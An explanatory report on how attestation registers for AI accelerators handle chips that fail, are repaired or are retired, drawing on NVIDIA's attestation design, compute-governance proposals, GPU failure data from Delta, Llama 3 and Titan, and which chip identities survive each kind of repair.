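# Attestation records for AI accelerators that fail, are repaired or are retired

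## How accelerators are attested, and why some drop out of the record

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the arithmetic of neural networks. Companies link thousands of these chips into clusters to train and run AI models. Many recent accelerators also support attestation, which means that on request the chip returns a signed statement about its identity, firmware and configuration that someone else can check.

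Cloud customers already use attestation to check a machine before they send it confidential data. Researchers in AI governance envisage a second use, where a regulator or treaty body would rely on attestations to keep track of the chips needed for large-scale training. But chips break. Technicians remove them and return them to the manufacturer, sell them or scrap them, and the attestations stop. Anyone who relied on those attestations then needs other records to find out where the chip went and whether it still works. Some parts of such a record exist in deployed products, some in standards and some only in policy papers, but nobody appears to have published a design that combines them.

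### One attestation from start to finish

*RFC 9334*, an architecture document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), provides the common vocabulary. The device being examined, called the attester, sends evidence to a verifier. The verifier appraises the evidence and issues a result, and a relying party acts on that result, for instance by releasing a decryption key. The verifier also needs information beforehand from two other roles. An endorser vouches for the device's ability to sign honestly, and a reference value provider publishes the measurements that an unaltered device should report. The manufacturer typically fills both roles.

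One organisation can hold several roles. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes a system in which the company supplies the reference values and runs the remote verifier for its own GPUs (graphics processing units, the most familiar kind of accelerator). A customer can also run a verifier locally.

The exchange starts when the verifier picks a random number, called a nonce. It picks a new one each time so that nobody can prepare an answer in advance. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* specifies a length of 32 bytes. Software on the host server passes the nonce to the chip, which combines it with measurements of its firmware and configuration and signs the result. Trust in that signature depends on a secret key installed in the chip at manufacture, called the device identity key. The vendor certifies the matching public key. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of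 AI Compute* that NVIDIA's H100 has keys fused into it at manufacture.

The report then goes back to the verifier, which runs a series of checks. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists them field by field, and most of the weight rests on these:

1. The nonce in the report must equal the one the verifier sent. A match shows that the chip signed after the question went out, so last month's answer cannot pass for today's.
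2. The signature must verify, which ties the report to a key in one particular chip.
3. The certificate for that key must lead up to NVIDIA through a chain of five certificates, and a firmware identifier in the certificate must match the report.
4. The certificates must still be in force. NVIDIA runs an online status service for this, covered in NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, and the possible answers are good, revoked and unknown.
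5. The measurements must match the reference values for that firmware and driver version.

If every check passes, the relying party gets a positive result along with details such as the hardware model, a unique device identifier and whether the chip's debug features are on.

An attestation result describes a device's state at roughly one moment. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a nonce shows the signature is recent but doesn't show when the device took the measurements, which may have been much earlier, for example at boot. The device's state can also change right after it signs. To track that state over time, a verifier has to request attestation repeatedly.

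### What a run of answers proves

A verifier might challenge every chip in a cluster once an hour. If it receives 1,000 valid answers with different identifiers in one hour, it can conclude that at least 1,000 genuine chips had power and a working connection in that hour and reported the expected firmware. One chip cannot answer for another unless someone has extracted a key. Over weeks, the answers form a history for each chip.

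The "at least" in that conclusion matters because attestation gives only a minimum count. Valid answers from 1,000 chips don't rule out a 1,001st that was never queried. The answers also don't establish who owns the chips or where they are, because NVIDIA's list of claims has no entry for owner or location. Birkholz and colleagues illustrate the ownership problem with laptops. A company may want to admit only the laptops it owns to its network, but the manufacturer's endorsement cannot distinguish those from every other healthy laptop of the same make.

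Reply times can also show roughly where a chip is. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's distance from the server that queried it can be at most half the round-trip time multiplied by the signal speed. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) stresses that a slow reply does not show that the chip is far away or outside a forbidden region, because a dishonest host can always add delay. The host can also stop responding.

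Chips that don't answer are the harder case. The register lists every known chip with its owner, place and state. If it lists R chips and A of them answered in the latest round, then R − A chips are unaccounted for. Attestation provides no further information about those chips, because a chip may fail to answer whether it is dead, on a shelf or in use in somebody else's building.

For the error "No GPU found", NVIDIA's troubleshooting guide advises users to check that the server detects the GPU and that the driver has loaded. For time-outs, it advises checking the driver settings and the connection to NVIDIA's service. The guide also tells users who cannot retrieve a report to make sure that confidential-computing mode is on, which suggests that an operator (the party that runs the cluster) can stop a working chip from attesting by turning that mode off.

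A failed check is much more informative than a missing one, because a report with the wrong measurements or a revoked certificate still came from some live chip.

### Why a customer can ignore a missing chip and a regulator can't

A cloud customer loses little when an attestation request gets no answer. Intel documents a typical arrangement in which a customer's application runs in a protected virtual machine with an NVIDIA GPU attached. Two independent verifiers, one from Intel and one from NVIDIA, appraise the virtual machine and the GPU. The customer wants to know whether the chip is currently sound enough to receive private data. In the IETF architecture, a relying party, here the customer, assumes a device is *not* compliant until it has good evidence otherwise. So if no answer comes, the customer withholds the data and rents another chip, without needing to know what happened to the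 first.

A chip that stops attesting is a problem for the regulator if the rule limits how much computing power an organisation may hold or what it may do with it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into checking that declared uses of large-scale compute follow the rules and checking that no undeclared uses exist. The second task includes ruling out hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips. A chip that attests every hour falls under the first task. If its operator reports it dead and quietly installs it elsewhere, it falls under the second, but the verifier's records show only a hardware fault. A missing attestation protects a customer by blocking the transaction, but it does not stop the operator from using the chip in breach of the regulator's rule.

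### Three ways out of a cluster

In a hypothetical server with eight accelerators, one chip responds to attestation requests every hour until 14:00, but does not respond at 15:00.

The operator may be able to repair the chip on site by reseating the board, replacing a cable or reinstalling the driver. Sometimes the chip's own repair functions are enough. For example, some of NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs can repair a faulty memory channel, a feature NVIDIA added partly to reduce unnecessary returns. By 09:00 on Wednesday the chip responds again with the same identity, leaving a nineteen-hour gap that the verifier can probably accept.

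If that doesn't work, the operator sends the unit back to its maker or seller under a return merchandise authorisation (RMA). The chip goes to a carrier and then a repair depot, and the gap in its attestation record may last weeks. The operator may get back the same chip or a replacement with a different identity. If it is a replacement, the old identity never attests again, and the operator can't use attestation to show what the vendor did with the old unit.

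The operator may instead retire the chip, withdrawing it permanently from the cluster for resale, storage, recycling or destruction. Operators also retire working chips to make room for newer ones. The verifier has no date by which it should expect to see a retired chip again.

At 15:00 on Tuesday the verifier cannot tell these apart, or distinguish any of them from diversion, the movement of a chip to a user, place or use that the rules forbid or that nobody declared. A claim of on-site repair starts to look odd after a few days and a claim of vendor return after a few months, but a claim that the chip was scrapped stays plausible indefinitely. Someone who wanted to keep a working chip out of the record would presumably choose that one. The vendor can suspend or revoke the chip's certificate in the meantime, but that has an effect only if somebody challenges the chip again.

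### Shavit's chip-owner directory

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) briefly addresses the problem in the context of governance. It proposes a way to verify compliance with rules on large training runs, whether a government is checking its own companies or states are checking one another. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the neural network held in their memory. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips and compare the fingerprints with the owner's account of what it had trained. Shavit does not trust remote attestation alone against a well-resourced cheat, because someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine its security features. The design therefore includes physical inspections, which begin with a check of the chip's serial number. A match confirms that the owner still has the chip and has not secretly resold it.

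Inspectors need a list of chips from which to draw a sample. Shavit proposes a "chip owner directory" that follows each chip from the fabrication plant through a chain of custody and records its final owner. The directory must then be kept up to date, "e.g., when chips are resold or damaged". A footnote adds that, in the rare case that one owner has many chips lost or destroyed beyond recognition, the verifier or an international consortium can investigate whether the owner is lying.

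The sampling mathematics shows why that footnote matters. A run of *H* operations over *T* days needs at least *H*/(*aT*) chips, where one chip performs *a* operations a day. If the owner has *C* chips on the list, a randomly chosen one took part with probability *H*/(*aTC*). It holds proof of the run if it also saved a fingerprint in the inspection period. By Shavit's figures, a run the size of Google's PaLM language model, about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, would occupy 82 H100 chips for a year. Catching it with 90% probability takes 29 inspections a year if the owner has 1,000 chips, and nearly 3,000 if the owner has 100,000.

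This assumes that the 82 chips are on the list. If the owner has already removed them as scrap, none of the listed chips took part, so inspectors cannot find one by sampling the list. They cannot rely on serial numbers either, because a chip supposedly destroyed beyond recognition has no serial number to read.

The footnote also does not define "a large number" of losses. Some losses are routine. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) cites a replacement rate of about 0.45% a year at one American supercomputing centre. At that rate, an owner of 100,000 chips would need to replace about 450 a year. If it reported 900, half of them falsely, it would have 450 working chips missing from the record while reporting losses of under 1%. Whether 450 chips matter depends on the rule. They are too few for today's largest training runs, but far more than some of the treaties people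 have since drafted would allow.

### What later proposals add

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) offers the most direct answer to Shavit's loophole. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be kept in a declared, monitored facility. The institute calculates that 16 H100s would take two years to reach the banned level. On the same assumptions, the 450 chips in the example above would take less than four weeks.

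Each country would submit a register of these clusters, with locations and, where available, serial numbers, and would renew it at least every 90 days. Broken, defective, surplus or decommissioned chips would still count as working until the treaty's technical body had coordinated the certification of their destruction. Counting them would remove most of the benefit of falsely reporting a failure. The treaty would also prohibit destroying chips without oversight, and salvaging and reselling their components without permission.

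The draft would burden honest repairs. It requires 14 days' notice and prior approval for any planned transfer of AI chips, except in safety or security emergencies. On a plain reading, a routine vendor return is a planned transfer, so an operator would have to keep each faulty chip for two weeks before shipping it and get approval again for the trip back. That seems tolerable for a treaty meant to stop superintelligence but rather heavy for ordinary regulation. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

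Other registry proposals from 2025 and 2026 address broken chips mostly by implication. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) assigns responsibility for a diverted chip to the latest holder in the chain of custody. An operator returning a chip to its vendor would therefore have a strong reason to get a signed receipt, since responsibility would pass to the vendor with the chip. The paper also argues that random audits would probably suffice, because a frontier training run needs so many chips that some evidence of diversion would turn up.

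*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a tamper-proof central registry of ownership, transfers, place of use and declared purpose. None of those four fields records whether the chip works. Ansari describes a registry that follows chips "from fabrication to deployment to destruction" and rates it as near-term, meaning it needs engineering but no fundamental research. That sequence has an end point for retired chips, but repairs happen partway through it and would need their own entries.

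An owner can also offer evidence that chips are idle. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that AI chips need racks, cooling and networking to run, so chips stacked on a table are not in operation. This evidence would suit a storeroom of retired hardware, but it shows only that the chips are off while someone is looking. An observer also can't tell by sight whether a chip is broken or still works.

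How much of this checking is worthwhile depends on how many missing chips a regime can tolerate. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of verification mechanisms, describes one approach built on a compute threshold, the quantity of computing power above which a violation becomes possible. Under a high threshold, a few hundred unexplained failures are negligible. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly tolerates some gaps in accounting for older chips that lack built-in verification features. It suggests a census of these chips, and expects that the computing power left unaccounted for could shrink to a level comparable to other marginal sources, such as consumer chips.

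The 2026 proposal in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* would directly test whether foreign owners still have their chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers export controls, would keep a registry of serial numbers. BIS or accredited auditors would draw some at random, and the owners would have to send in those chips. Officials would check them against export and inventory records, then return them. Failure to comply, a late arrival or signs of tampering would trigger further investigation or an on-site audit. An owner who had diverted a selected chip might claim that it had recently failed and been scrapped. To prevent this, the registry would need to require that owners report a failure before the draw for it to count as an excuse.

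## How often accelerators fail, are repaired and are replaced

If an owner of 100,000 chips reports 900 of them dead in a year, a verifier needs to know whether that is normal. Operators and researchers have published figures on accelerator failures, but the figures differ by a factor of thousands. Most of that spread comes from definitions, because people use "failure" for four different counts:

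- Errors are entries that the chip or its driver writes to a log. One faulty chip can write thousands.
- Job interruptions are programs that stopped early. One bad chip can stop a job that spans thousands of good ones, and a bug in a user's code can stop a job on perfect hardware.
- Chips out of service are chips that the operator has stopped giving work while it reboots, tests or repairs them.
- Chips replaced are chips that a technician has pulled and swapped for another unit.

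Taking a chip out of service changes its state in the register, and replacing it puts a new identity in its place. Logged errors and crashed jobs do not change the register.

### Errors and crashed jobs on Delta

*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) studies Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with 1,168 NVIDIA GPUs. Most of its results cover 848 A40 and A100 GPUs in 206 nodes (servers with four or eight GPUs each) from January 2022 to May 2024.

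Cui and colleagues searched the system logs for serious GPU errors and merged identical messages that came from the same GPU within five seconds of each other. That left 63,253 errors in 855 days, or about one per node every 67 hours. But 61% of them were a single type, a memory error that the chip had failed to contain, and one faulty GPU produced 99% of those, or about three-fifths of all the errors in the study. When they left out the worst GPU for each type of error, the average interval rose from 67 hours to 190.

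Users submitted about 1.4 million jobs to Delta's GPU nodes, and roughly a quarter failed. The study attributes 4,322 of those failures to GPU errors because a GPU error occurred in the twenty seconds before each one. In 3,760 of these cases, the memory management unit reported an error, which it can also do when a user's buggy code requests an invalid address. Some of these failures were therefore probably caused by programming mistakes.

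Delta's operators take a GPU out of service by taking out its whole node. They let the node's running jobs finish and send it no new ones, then reboot it and run a health check. The node returns to service if it passes, and otherwise stays out until someone replaces the GPU. The whole process can take up to 48 hours, though the study's expected time is 0.3 hours. In an attested cluster, rebooting an eight-GPU node because of one faulty GPU would also interrupt attestation from the seven healthy ones.

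Cui and colleagues calculate that each node was available 99.5% of the time, based on 67 hours between errors and 0.3 hours to recover. They assume that every logged error took a node down, which they acknowledge is conservative. They also report 5,700 node-hours lost to GPU downtime, or 0.13% of the about 4.2 million node-hours that the 206 nodes had in the period, so actual availability was probably closer to 99.9%.

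The study does not count replacements, but it says staff probably replaced the GPUs with the worst memory faults. Six GPUs had double-bit errors, in which two bits of stored data flip and the chip can detect the damage but not correct it. Four had run out of spare memory rows to substitute for faulty ones. The two groups may overlap, and neither includes GPUs that staff replaced for other reasons.

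Delta's error logs alone are not enough to count GPU replacements, because the study identifies each GPU by its node and bus address, which is in effect its slot. If a technician swaps the GPU, the new one gets the same label as the old one.

Delta also has 320 H100s, but their results are early. From August 2024 they logged 112 errors, about one every 4,114 hours. They ran at around 20% utilisation, and some had no work, so it's hard to conclude that H100s are more reliable.

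### Interruptions to Llama 3

Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models reports 466 interruptions during a 54-day period of training the largest model on up to 16,384 H100s. Meta had planned 47 of them. It attributed 148 of the 419 unexpected interruptions to faulty GPUs and another 72 to the GPUs' memory.

Interruptions track hardware faults more closely here than on Delta. All the GPUs were running the same job, so a serious fault in any one could stop it, and there weren't thousands of separate users with their own bugs. But the number of interruptions is not the number of GPUs that left the cluster. Some GPUs may have recovered after a reset, one may have caused several interruptions, and technicians may have replaced others during planned maintenance.

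### How Titan replaced half its GPUs

Replacements are much better recorded for an older machine, Titan, a Cray supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. It ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 NVIDIA K20X GPUs, one per node. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 30,000 GPUs served in it. Titan needed three rounds of rework, two on the GPUs' mechanical assembly and one on their circuit boards.

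*GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* (Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, 2018) reports that Titan at first had about one failure a week, fewer than the projected one a day. Failures began to climb in July 2015, and at the peak Titan lost an average of 12 nodes a day. Oak Ridge, Cray and NVIDIA eventually traced the problem to a manufacturing defect on the circuit board that carries the GPU. Min and colleagues identify the failing parts as resistors.

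The defect was not in the GPU chip, so many of the failed cards presumably still had working chips. An operator who reported those cards as dead chips would have made an honest mistake.

Oak Ridge could not easily repair the cards, so it replaced roughly 8,500 of them by early 2017 and 9,500 by that July. It would have replaced more, but NVIDIA no longer made the part. NVIDIA therefore predicted which GPUs would fail next from their age, position and exposure to heat, and Oak Ridge replaced those most likely to fail in advance. At the peak of the failures, the predictions were over 90% accurate. The total of 9,500 depends on these predictions and the supply of spares as well as on how many cards failed.

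The removal rate also depends on the operator's rule for pulling a card. *Reliability Lessons Learned From GPU Experience With The Titan Supercomputer* (Tiwari, Gupta and colleagues, 2015), which covers June 2013 to February 2015, describes how staff took cards with double-bit errors out of production and tested them further. Zimmer and colleagues describe a looser rule, in which staff waited until a GPU had several such errors because healthy hardware occasionally produces one. An operator can therefore raise or lower its removal rate by changing the threshold, without any change in the hardware.

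### One life history per GPU

Analysts can count Titan's GPU replacements because its records track serial numbers. *The Use of Variational Inference for Lifetime Data with Spatial Correlations* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes two sources for these histories, inventory runs and failure logs. An inventory run lists the serial number in each position. If a GPU is there in one run and gone in the next, someone removed it in between. The failure logs give the type of fault, which an analyst can match to the GPU in that position at the time.

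The resulting file has one row for each period a GPU spent in one position. Dash, in *SMC 2021*, lists its seven fields: serial number, location, time of insertion, time of removal, length of stay, whether the GPU left Titan for good, and, if so, why. The reason is usually a double-bit error or an "off the bus" failure, where the host processor loses its connection to the GPU. Wang and colleagues print an extract in which the GPU with serial number 323512026108, at column 9, row 1, cage 0, slot 0, node 2, went off the bus after 4.00 years.

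The raw records needed a lot of cleaning. Titan's cabinets had 19,200 node positions, 512 more than it had GPUs, and the data set *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Shankar, Ostrouchov and colleagues, 2020) includes a list of service nodes to exclude. Some insertion and removal records also overlapped, making two GPUs appear to share one position. Diamond and Gilbert (2026) had to resolve these overlaps before they could model Oak Ridge's replacement decisions in *Scalable Structural Estimation of Networked Infrastructure*.

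GPUs that moved were harder to handle. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *SMC 2021 Data Challenge* notes that technicians could remove a GPU after a failure, repair it and install it elsewhere. Healthy GPUs probably moved too. Four nodes shared a removable board called a blade, and a reader's notes on *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* describe technicians removing the whole blade to replace one GPU, then reinstalling the blade in a different location. If those notes are right, one fault could change the recorded position of three healthy GPUs.

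Min and colleagues simplify these moves by assigning each GPU to the position where it spent most of its service time, while Diamond and Gilbert keep only a GPU's time in its first position if staff later reused it elsewhere. Either choice is reasonable for studying the effect of heat, but a register would need to record every move.

Diamond and Gilbert also exclude replacements due to manufacturer defects, coordinated warranty refreshes and Titan's final decommissioning, because they want to study day-to-day decisions. These events are some of the most important for a register, because many identities change at once.

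Even the GPU replacements kept in the Titan analysis came in clusters. Staff were more likely to replace a GPU if another in the same cage (a group of up to 32) had failed that month or if they had replaced one there the month before. The effect of age was about three times as strong in the hottest cages as in the coolest. This clustering matters to anyone who uses rates like Titan's to judge an operator's reports.

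### What the counts come to per year

Dividing each count by the GPU-years it covers makes these systems comparable. One GPU-year is one GPU in place for one year. Delta's 848 GPUs over 855 days make 1,986 GPU-years, and Meta's 16,384 GPUs over 54 days make 2,424.

| System and period | What the count covers | Count ÷ GPU-years | Per 100 GPU-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta, 2022–24 | Logged errors | 63,253 ÷ 1,986 | about 3,200 |
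| Delta, 2022–24 | Failed jobs blamed on GPU errors | 4,322 ÷ 1,986 | about 220 |
| Llama 3, 54 days | Interruptions blamed on GPUs or their memory | 220 ÷ 2,424 | about 9 |
| Titan, 2013–15 | Additional GPUs brought in | 631 ÷ 56,064 | about 1 |
| Titan, January 2016 to July 2017 | GPUs replaced | 9,500 ÷ 28,032 | about 34 |

Only the two Titan rows approximate a replacement rate, and both involve some inference. Min and colleagues count 19,319 GPUs that Oak Ridge first installed before 2016. Titan had 18,688 GPU places, so about 631 must have been replacements installed during the first three years. That figure misses swaps that put a repaired GPU back into the machine, because no new serial number appeared, and it is reliable only if the cleaned data are complete. The later row depends on the assumption that all 9,500 replacements took place after the start of 2016.

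The difference between the rows is much larger than the uncertainty. The annual rate for the same model of GPU in the same building rose from about 1% to about 34%, mostly because of one defective component. An average over Titan's whole life would therefore be misleading for both periods.

Most of the later replacements don't seem to have followed a failure. Min and colleagues find 3,093 double-bit failures and 1,127 off-the-bus failures among the GPUs from before 2016, or 4,220 in all. Even if every one of those failures led to a replacement by July 2017, more than 5,000 of the 9,500 replaced GPUs had no recorded failure of either type. If all 19,319 GPUs had run for a full seven years, 4,220 failures would be a rate of about 3% a year. Many GPUs were removed much earlier, so the true rate was higher.

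The new GPUs failed less often than the old ones. In a simplified calculation, Zimmer and colleagues assume that the 9,500 nodes with new GPUs lose one node a day in total, and the 9,188 nodes with old GPUs lose five. Those rates are about 4% and 20% of nodes a year, and they describe one machine at one time.

In a fleet of 100,000, 900 replacements would be ordinary by the standard of Titan's years with few failures, but twice the number implied by the 0.45% rate in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. It is unclear how well either rate applies to current accelerators. Diamond and Gilbert caution that Titan's hardware differs substantially from that of today's large AI clusters. They still used its records in 2026, partly because operators rarely release such detailed data.

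### How many removed units were sound

Repair depots label a unit "no fault found" if it was removed as faulty but then passes every test. None of the counts above measures how often this happens or what share of removed chips returned to service.

A fair number of removed accelerators are probably sound. Cosmic rays can cause a double-bit error in a healthy chip. According to Cui and colleagues, an off-the-bus failure often comes from a loose connection between the GPU and the motherboard. Reseating the unit might fix that. Tiwari and colleagues describe how staff on Titan tried to separate passing faults from lasting ones by stress-testing suspect cards in a "hot-spare cluster", a separate set of machines. The staff returned a card to the vendor once it had reached a threshold number of double-bit errors.

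A depot could also miss a real fault. Tiwari and colleagues found fewer double-bit errors in the counts stored on Titan's cards than in its console logs. They suspect that the node often shut down before the card could save the error. Someone who examined only the card might find no recorded errors on a unit that had crashed several jobs.

Repair times are just as hard to determine. Delta's 0.3 hours mostly covers draining and rebooting a node, so it doesn't show how long a vendor takes to repair a card. Titan's history file is more promising because it can be used to calculate how long a GPU was out of the machine between its removal from one position and its insertion in another. An analyst could also calculate what share of removed GPUs came back. But the time out of the machine would include any weeks a repaired GPU spent in storage waiting for an open position, and none of the file's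 seven fields records test results or trips to the vendor.

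## Which identity survives a repair

Titan's records track each GPU by a serial number, but a repair can separate that number from the chip. The number probably belonged to the GPU's circuit board, because NVIDIA's management software reports board serial numbers. If a depot had taken a working chip off one of Titan's defective boards and soldered it to a new board, the records would have shown one GPU leaving for good and a different one arriving.

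### Five identities and who can change them

An accelerator in a server has at least five identities:

- The device identity key is in the chip's fuses, where nobody can change it. Only one security processor on the H100 can read it, according to Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*.
- The chip's unique ID is a string that software can read, such as the UUID on NVIDIA's GPUs. An operator can't normally alter it, but dishonest software on the host can report a false one unless the chip's signature covers it.
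- The board's serial number comes from the board's maker. It changes when a depot fits a new board.
- The server's identity includes the serial number of the chassis and the keys in security chips on the motherboard. The server's maker sets these, and whoever replaces the motherboard changes at least some of them.
- The asset tag is the operator's own label, usually a sticker with an entry in an inventory database. The operator can move or reissue it at will.

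NVIDIA's software treats a GPU's unique ID and serial number as separate identifiers. Its command-line tool lets an administrator select a GPU by either one, and its *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) lists a separate look-up function for each. Some boards don't report a serial number. A participant in *Nvidia gpu serial numbers*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, looked through output posted online and found that GeForce consumer cards always gave "N/A".

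Inspectors and remote verifiers identify accelerators differently. Shavit's inspections begin with a serial number, as does the sampling scheme in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. An inspector can read the number off a label even if the chip is dead. A remote verifier has only the signed report, and NVIDIA's attestation results contain no board serial number. Inspectors and remote verifiers can match their records only if somebody has recorded which signing key belongs to which board.

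A server can also have several signing identities. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* describes a switch tray for its GB200 systems, whose switch chips connect GPUs to one another. The tray has six identities, one each for the management controller, a programmable chip, the host processor's start-up firmware and two switch chips, plus one in a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that stores keys. NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* (2026) traces the TPM's key through a certificate authority for the factory up to NVIDIA's root. Replacing one of these parts may change one identity and leave the other five unchanged.

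### NVIDIA's certificate chain

The H100's device identity key never changes, but the chip signs attestation reports with a separate attestation key. Gu and colleagues describe how the chip derives the attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of certain firmware. Changing that firmware therefore produces a new attestation key, while reloading the same version should reproduce the old one.

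Five certificates connect the attestation key to NVIDIA:

1. The root certificate is NVIDIA's own. The verifier uses a local copy, so a compromised driver cannot substitute a false one.
2. The model certificate comes next in the chain.
3. The provisioner certificate belongs to the authority that certifies individual chips.
4. The device identity certificate identifies one chip.
5. The attestation certificate contains the public half of the attestation key. The device identity key signs it.

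The GPU supplies the device identity and attestation certificates, and the driver supplies the rest of the chain. A repair depot can change the firmware and get a new certificate at the bottom of the chain, but it cannot give one chip another chip's device identity.

NVIDIA's attestation results follow an IETF standard, *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*. In version 3.0 of NVIDIA's claims, the chip's identifier is a "ueid", or universal entity ID. Version 1.0 also included the UUID.

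NVIDIA does not explain in its list of claims how it derives the ueid. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, includes a sample result that attaches a ueid to the entry for a security processor inside the GPU. This suggests that the ID belongs to the chip and not the board, but the result is only a sample, and its ueid is a placeholder that counts from 1 to 15.

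The same draft has an optional field for the public attestation key. A register that identified chips by this key could list the same H100 as a new chip after a firmware update. The Open Compute Project's *OCP Profile for IETF Entity Attestation Token*, a format for data-centre hardware generally, makes the ueid optional and requires the certificate for the attestation key but not the rest of the chain. A register would do better to store the device identity certificate.

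### Caliptra's permanent and renewable identities

A permanent identity suits a register, but the owner cannot replace its secret if somebody copied it before the chip was delivered. Caliptra therefore gives each chip an additional identity that the owner can renew. It is an open design for a root of trust, the small part of a chip that holds its keys and measures its firmware. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project, and CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) lists data-centre processors, GPUs and drives among its targets. The CHIPS Alliance specification (2025) names chips from Google, Microsoft and AMD as committed to the design, but not NVIDIA's GPUs.

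The permanent identity, called IDevID, starts from a 512-bit encrypted seed in the chip's fuses. When the chip powers on, its hardware decrypts the seed, derives the IDevID key from it and erases the decrypted copy. The vendor certifies the key at manufacture. According to the specification, nobody can renew it.

The renewable identity, LDevID, depends on the same secret plus 256 bits of "field entropy", stored in fuses that the owner can burn after delivery. After the owner burns them and resets the chip, the chip has a new LDevID key, and the IDevID key signs a certificate for it. Someone who stole only the factory secret cannot work out the new key. The owner records the new LDevID and from then on should not accept a different one just because the IDevID key signed its certificate, unless the chip goes through the owner's admission process again.

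A fuse burns only once, so the owner can renew the identity only a few times. The specification divides the fuses into four slots of 8 bytes in one place and two slots of 16 bytes in another. A second-hand buyer may find no unused slots left. The chip still works and can prove its identity, but the new owner cannot exclude someone who copied the fuses earlier.

The CHIPS Alliance warns that LDevID does not protect against an attacker who reads the fuses after the owner has programmed them, for example when the chip is returned to the vendor. A cautious owner might therefore program another fuse slot when the chip comes back. This would change LDevID but not IDevID, so a register keyed on LDevID would count the repaired chip as a new one. LDevID certificates also have no general revocation service. The specification suggests that owners keep a list of the certificates they accept, or revoke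 a certificate authority further up the chain. A regulator counting chips should use IDevID, and the owner can use LDevID to decide whether to trust a chip.

Other designs separate the manufacturer's identity from the owner's in similar ways. OpenTitan is another open root-of-trust project, and its *Identities and Root Keys* describes an owner identity that should stay fixed for as long as one party owns the device. A participant in the IETF's *802.1AR device identity* mailing-list thread compares the ueid to IDevID, and the SUEID, a semi-permanent ID that later owners can set, to LDevID. NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates* shows a networking device with a factory certificate in write-protected memory and extra slots for customers' own certificate chains. For the separate security chips on NVIDIA's boards, however, *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2025) rules out attestation certificates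 from anyone but NVIDIA.

### What each repair changes

A firmware reload leaves all five identities alone. The attestation key may change, as may the measurements that a verifier checks at readmission.

Memory repair also usually leaves the device identity key unchanged. An H100's memory is in the same package as its processor, so a technician cannot swap it like a server's memory sticks. Gu and colleagues, writing about physical attacks, note that opening such packages is likely to destroy the silicon. Instead, the chip uses its own repair functions. If those aren't enough, the depot probably has to replace the whole package, which gives the unit a new key even if the invoice lists only a memory repair.

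Replacing a component on the board, such as one of Titan's resistors, normally preserves every identity too, but some small parts store data. Gu and colleagues report that a memory chip attached to the GPU can hold the setting for confidential-computing mode. If a technician replaces that chip, the GPU may come back with the mode off and fail to attest until the operator turns it on. Some boards also have an external root of trust, a separate security chip that checks the GPU's firmware before it runs. A replacement security chip would have its own certificates, but the GPU's device identity key would stay the same.

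Moving a chip to a new board preserves its key but breaks the link to the old serial number. If the asset tag was stuck to the old board, the operator has to replace the tag too. It is unclear how often depots move data-centre chips to new boards. A depot can also solder a new chip to the old board, which leaves every visible label the same.

Perhaps more often, the vendor replaces the whole module (the chip with its board). The device identity key, unique ID and board serial number all change, while the server and slot stay the same.

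If technicians replace a server but move its old modules into the new one, the chips keep their identities and only the server's identity changes. The draft by Kostal and colleagues includes an Intel identifier for the physical server that could show the change. NVIDIA's results can also identify a GPU's links to the switch chips in its system, and NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims* lists a corresponding field for the switches. A verifier that collected both might notice that a module had moved. If the vendor replaces both the server and its modules, none of the old hardware identities remain.

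No vendor appears to have published a table like the one below. Its entries are inferred from where each identity is stored, assuming that the unique ID stays with the chip.

| Repair | Device identity key and unique ID | Attestation key | Board serial number | Server identity | Asset tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware reload | Kept | New if the relevant firmware changed | Kept | Kept | Kept |
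| Memory repair inside the chip | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Board component replaced | Kept | Kept | Kept, unless the part stored it | Kept | Kept |
| Chip moved to a new board | Kept | Kept if the firmware is the same | New | Kept | Lost if it was on the old board |
| New chip on the old board | New | New | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Module replaced | New | New | New | Kept | Operator decides |
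| Server replaced, modules kept | Kept | Kept if the firmware is the same | Kept | New | Chip's kept, server's up to operator |
| Server and modules replaced | New | New | New | New | Operator decides |

### One chip counted as two

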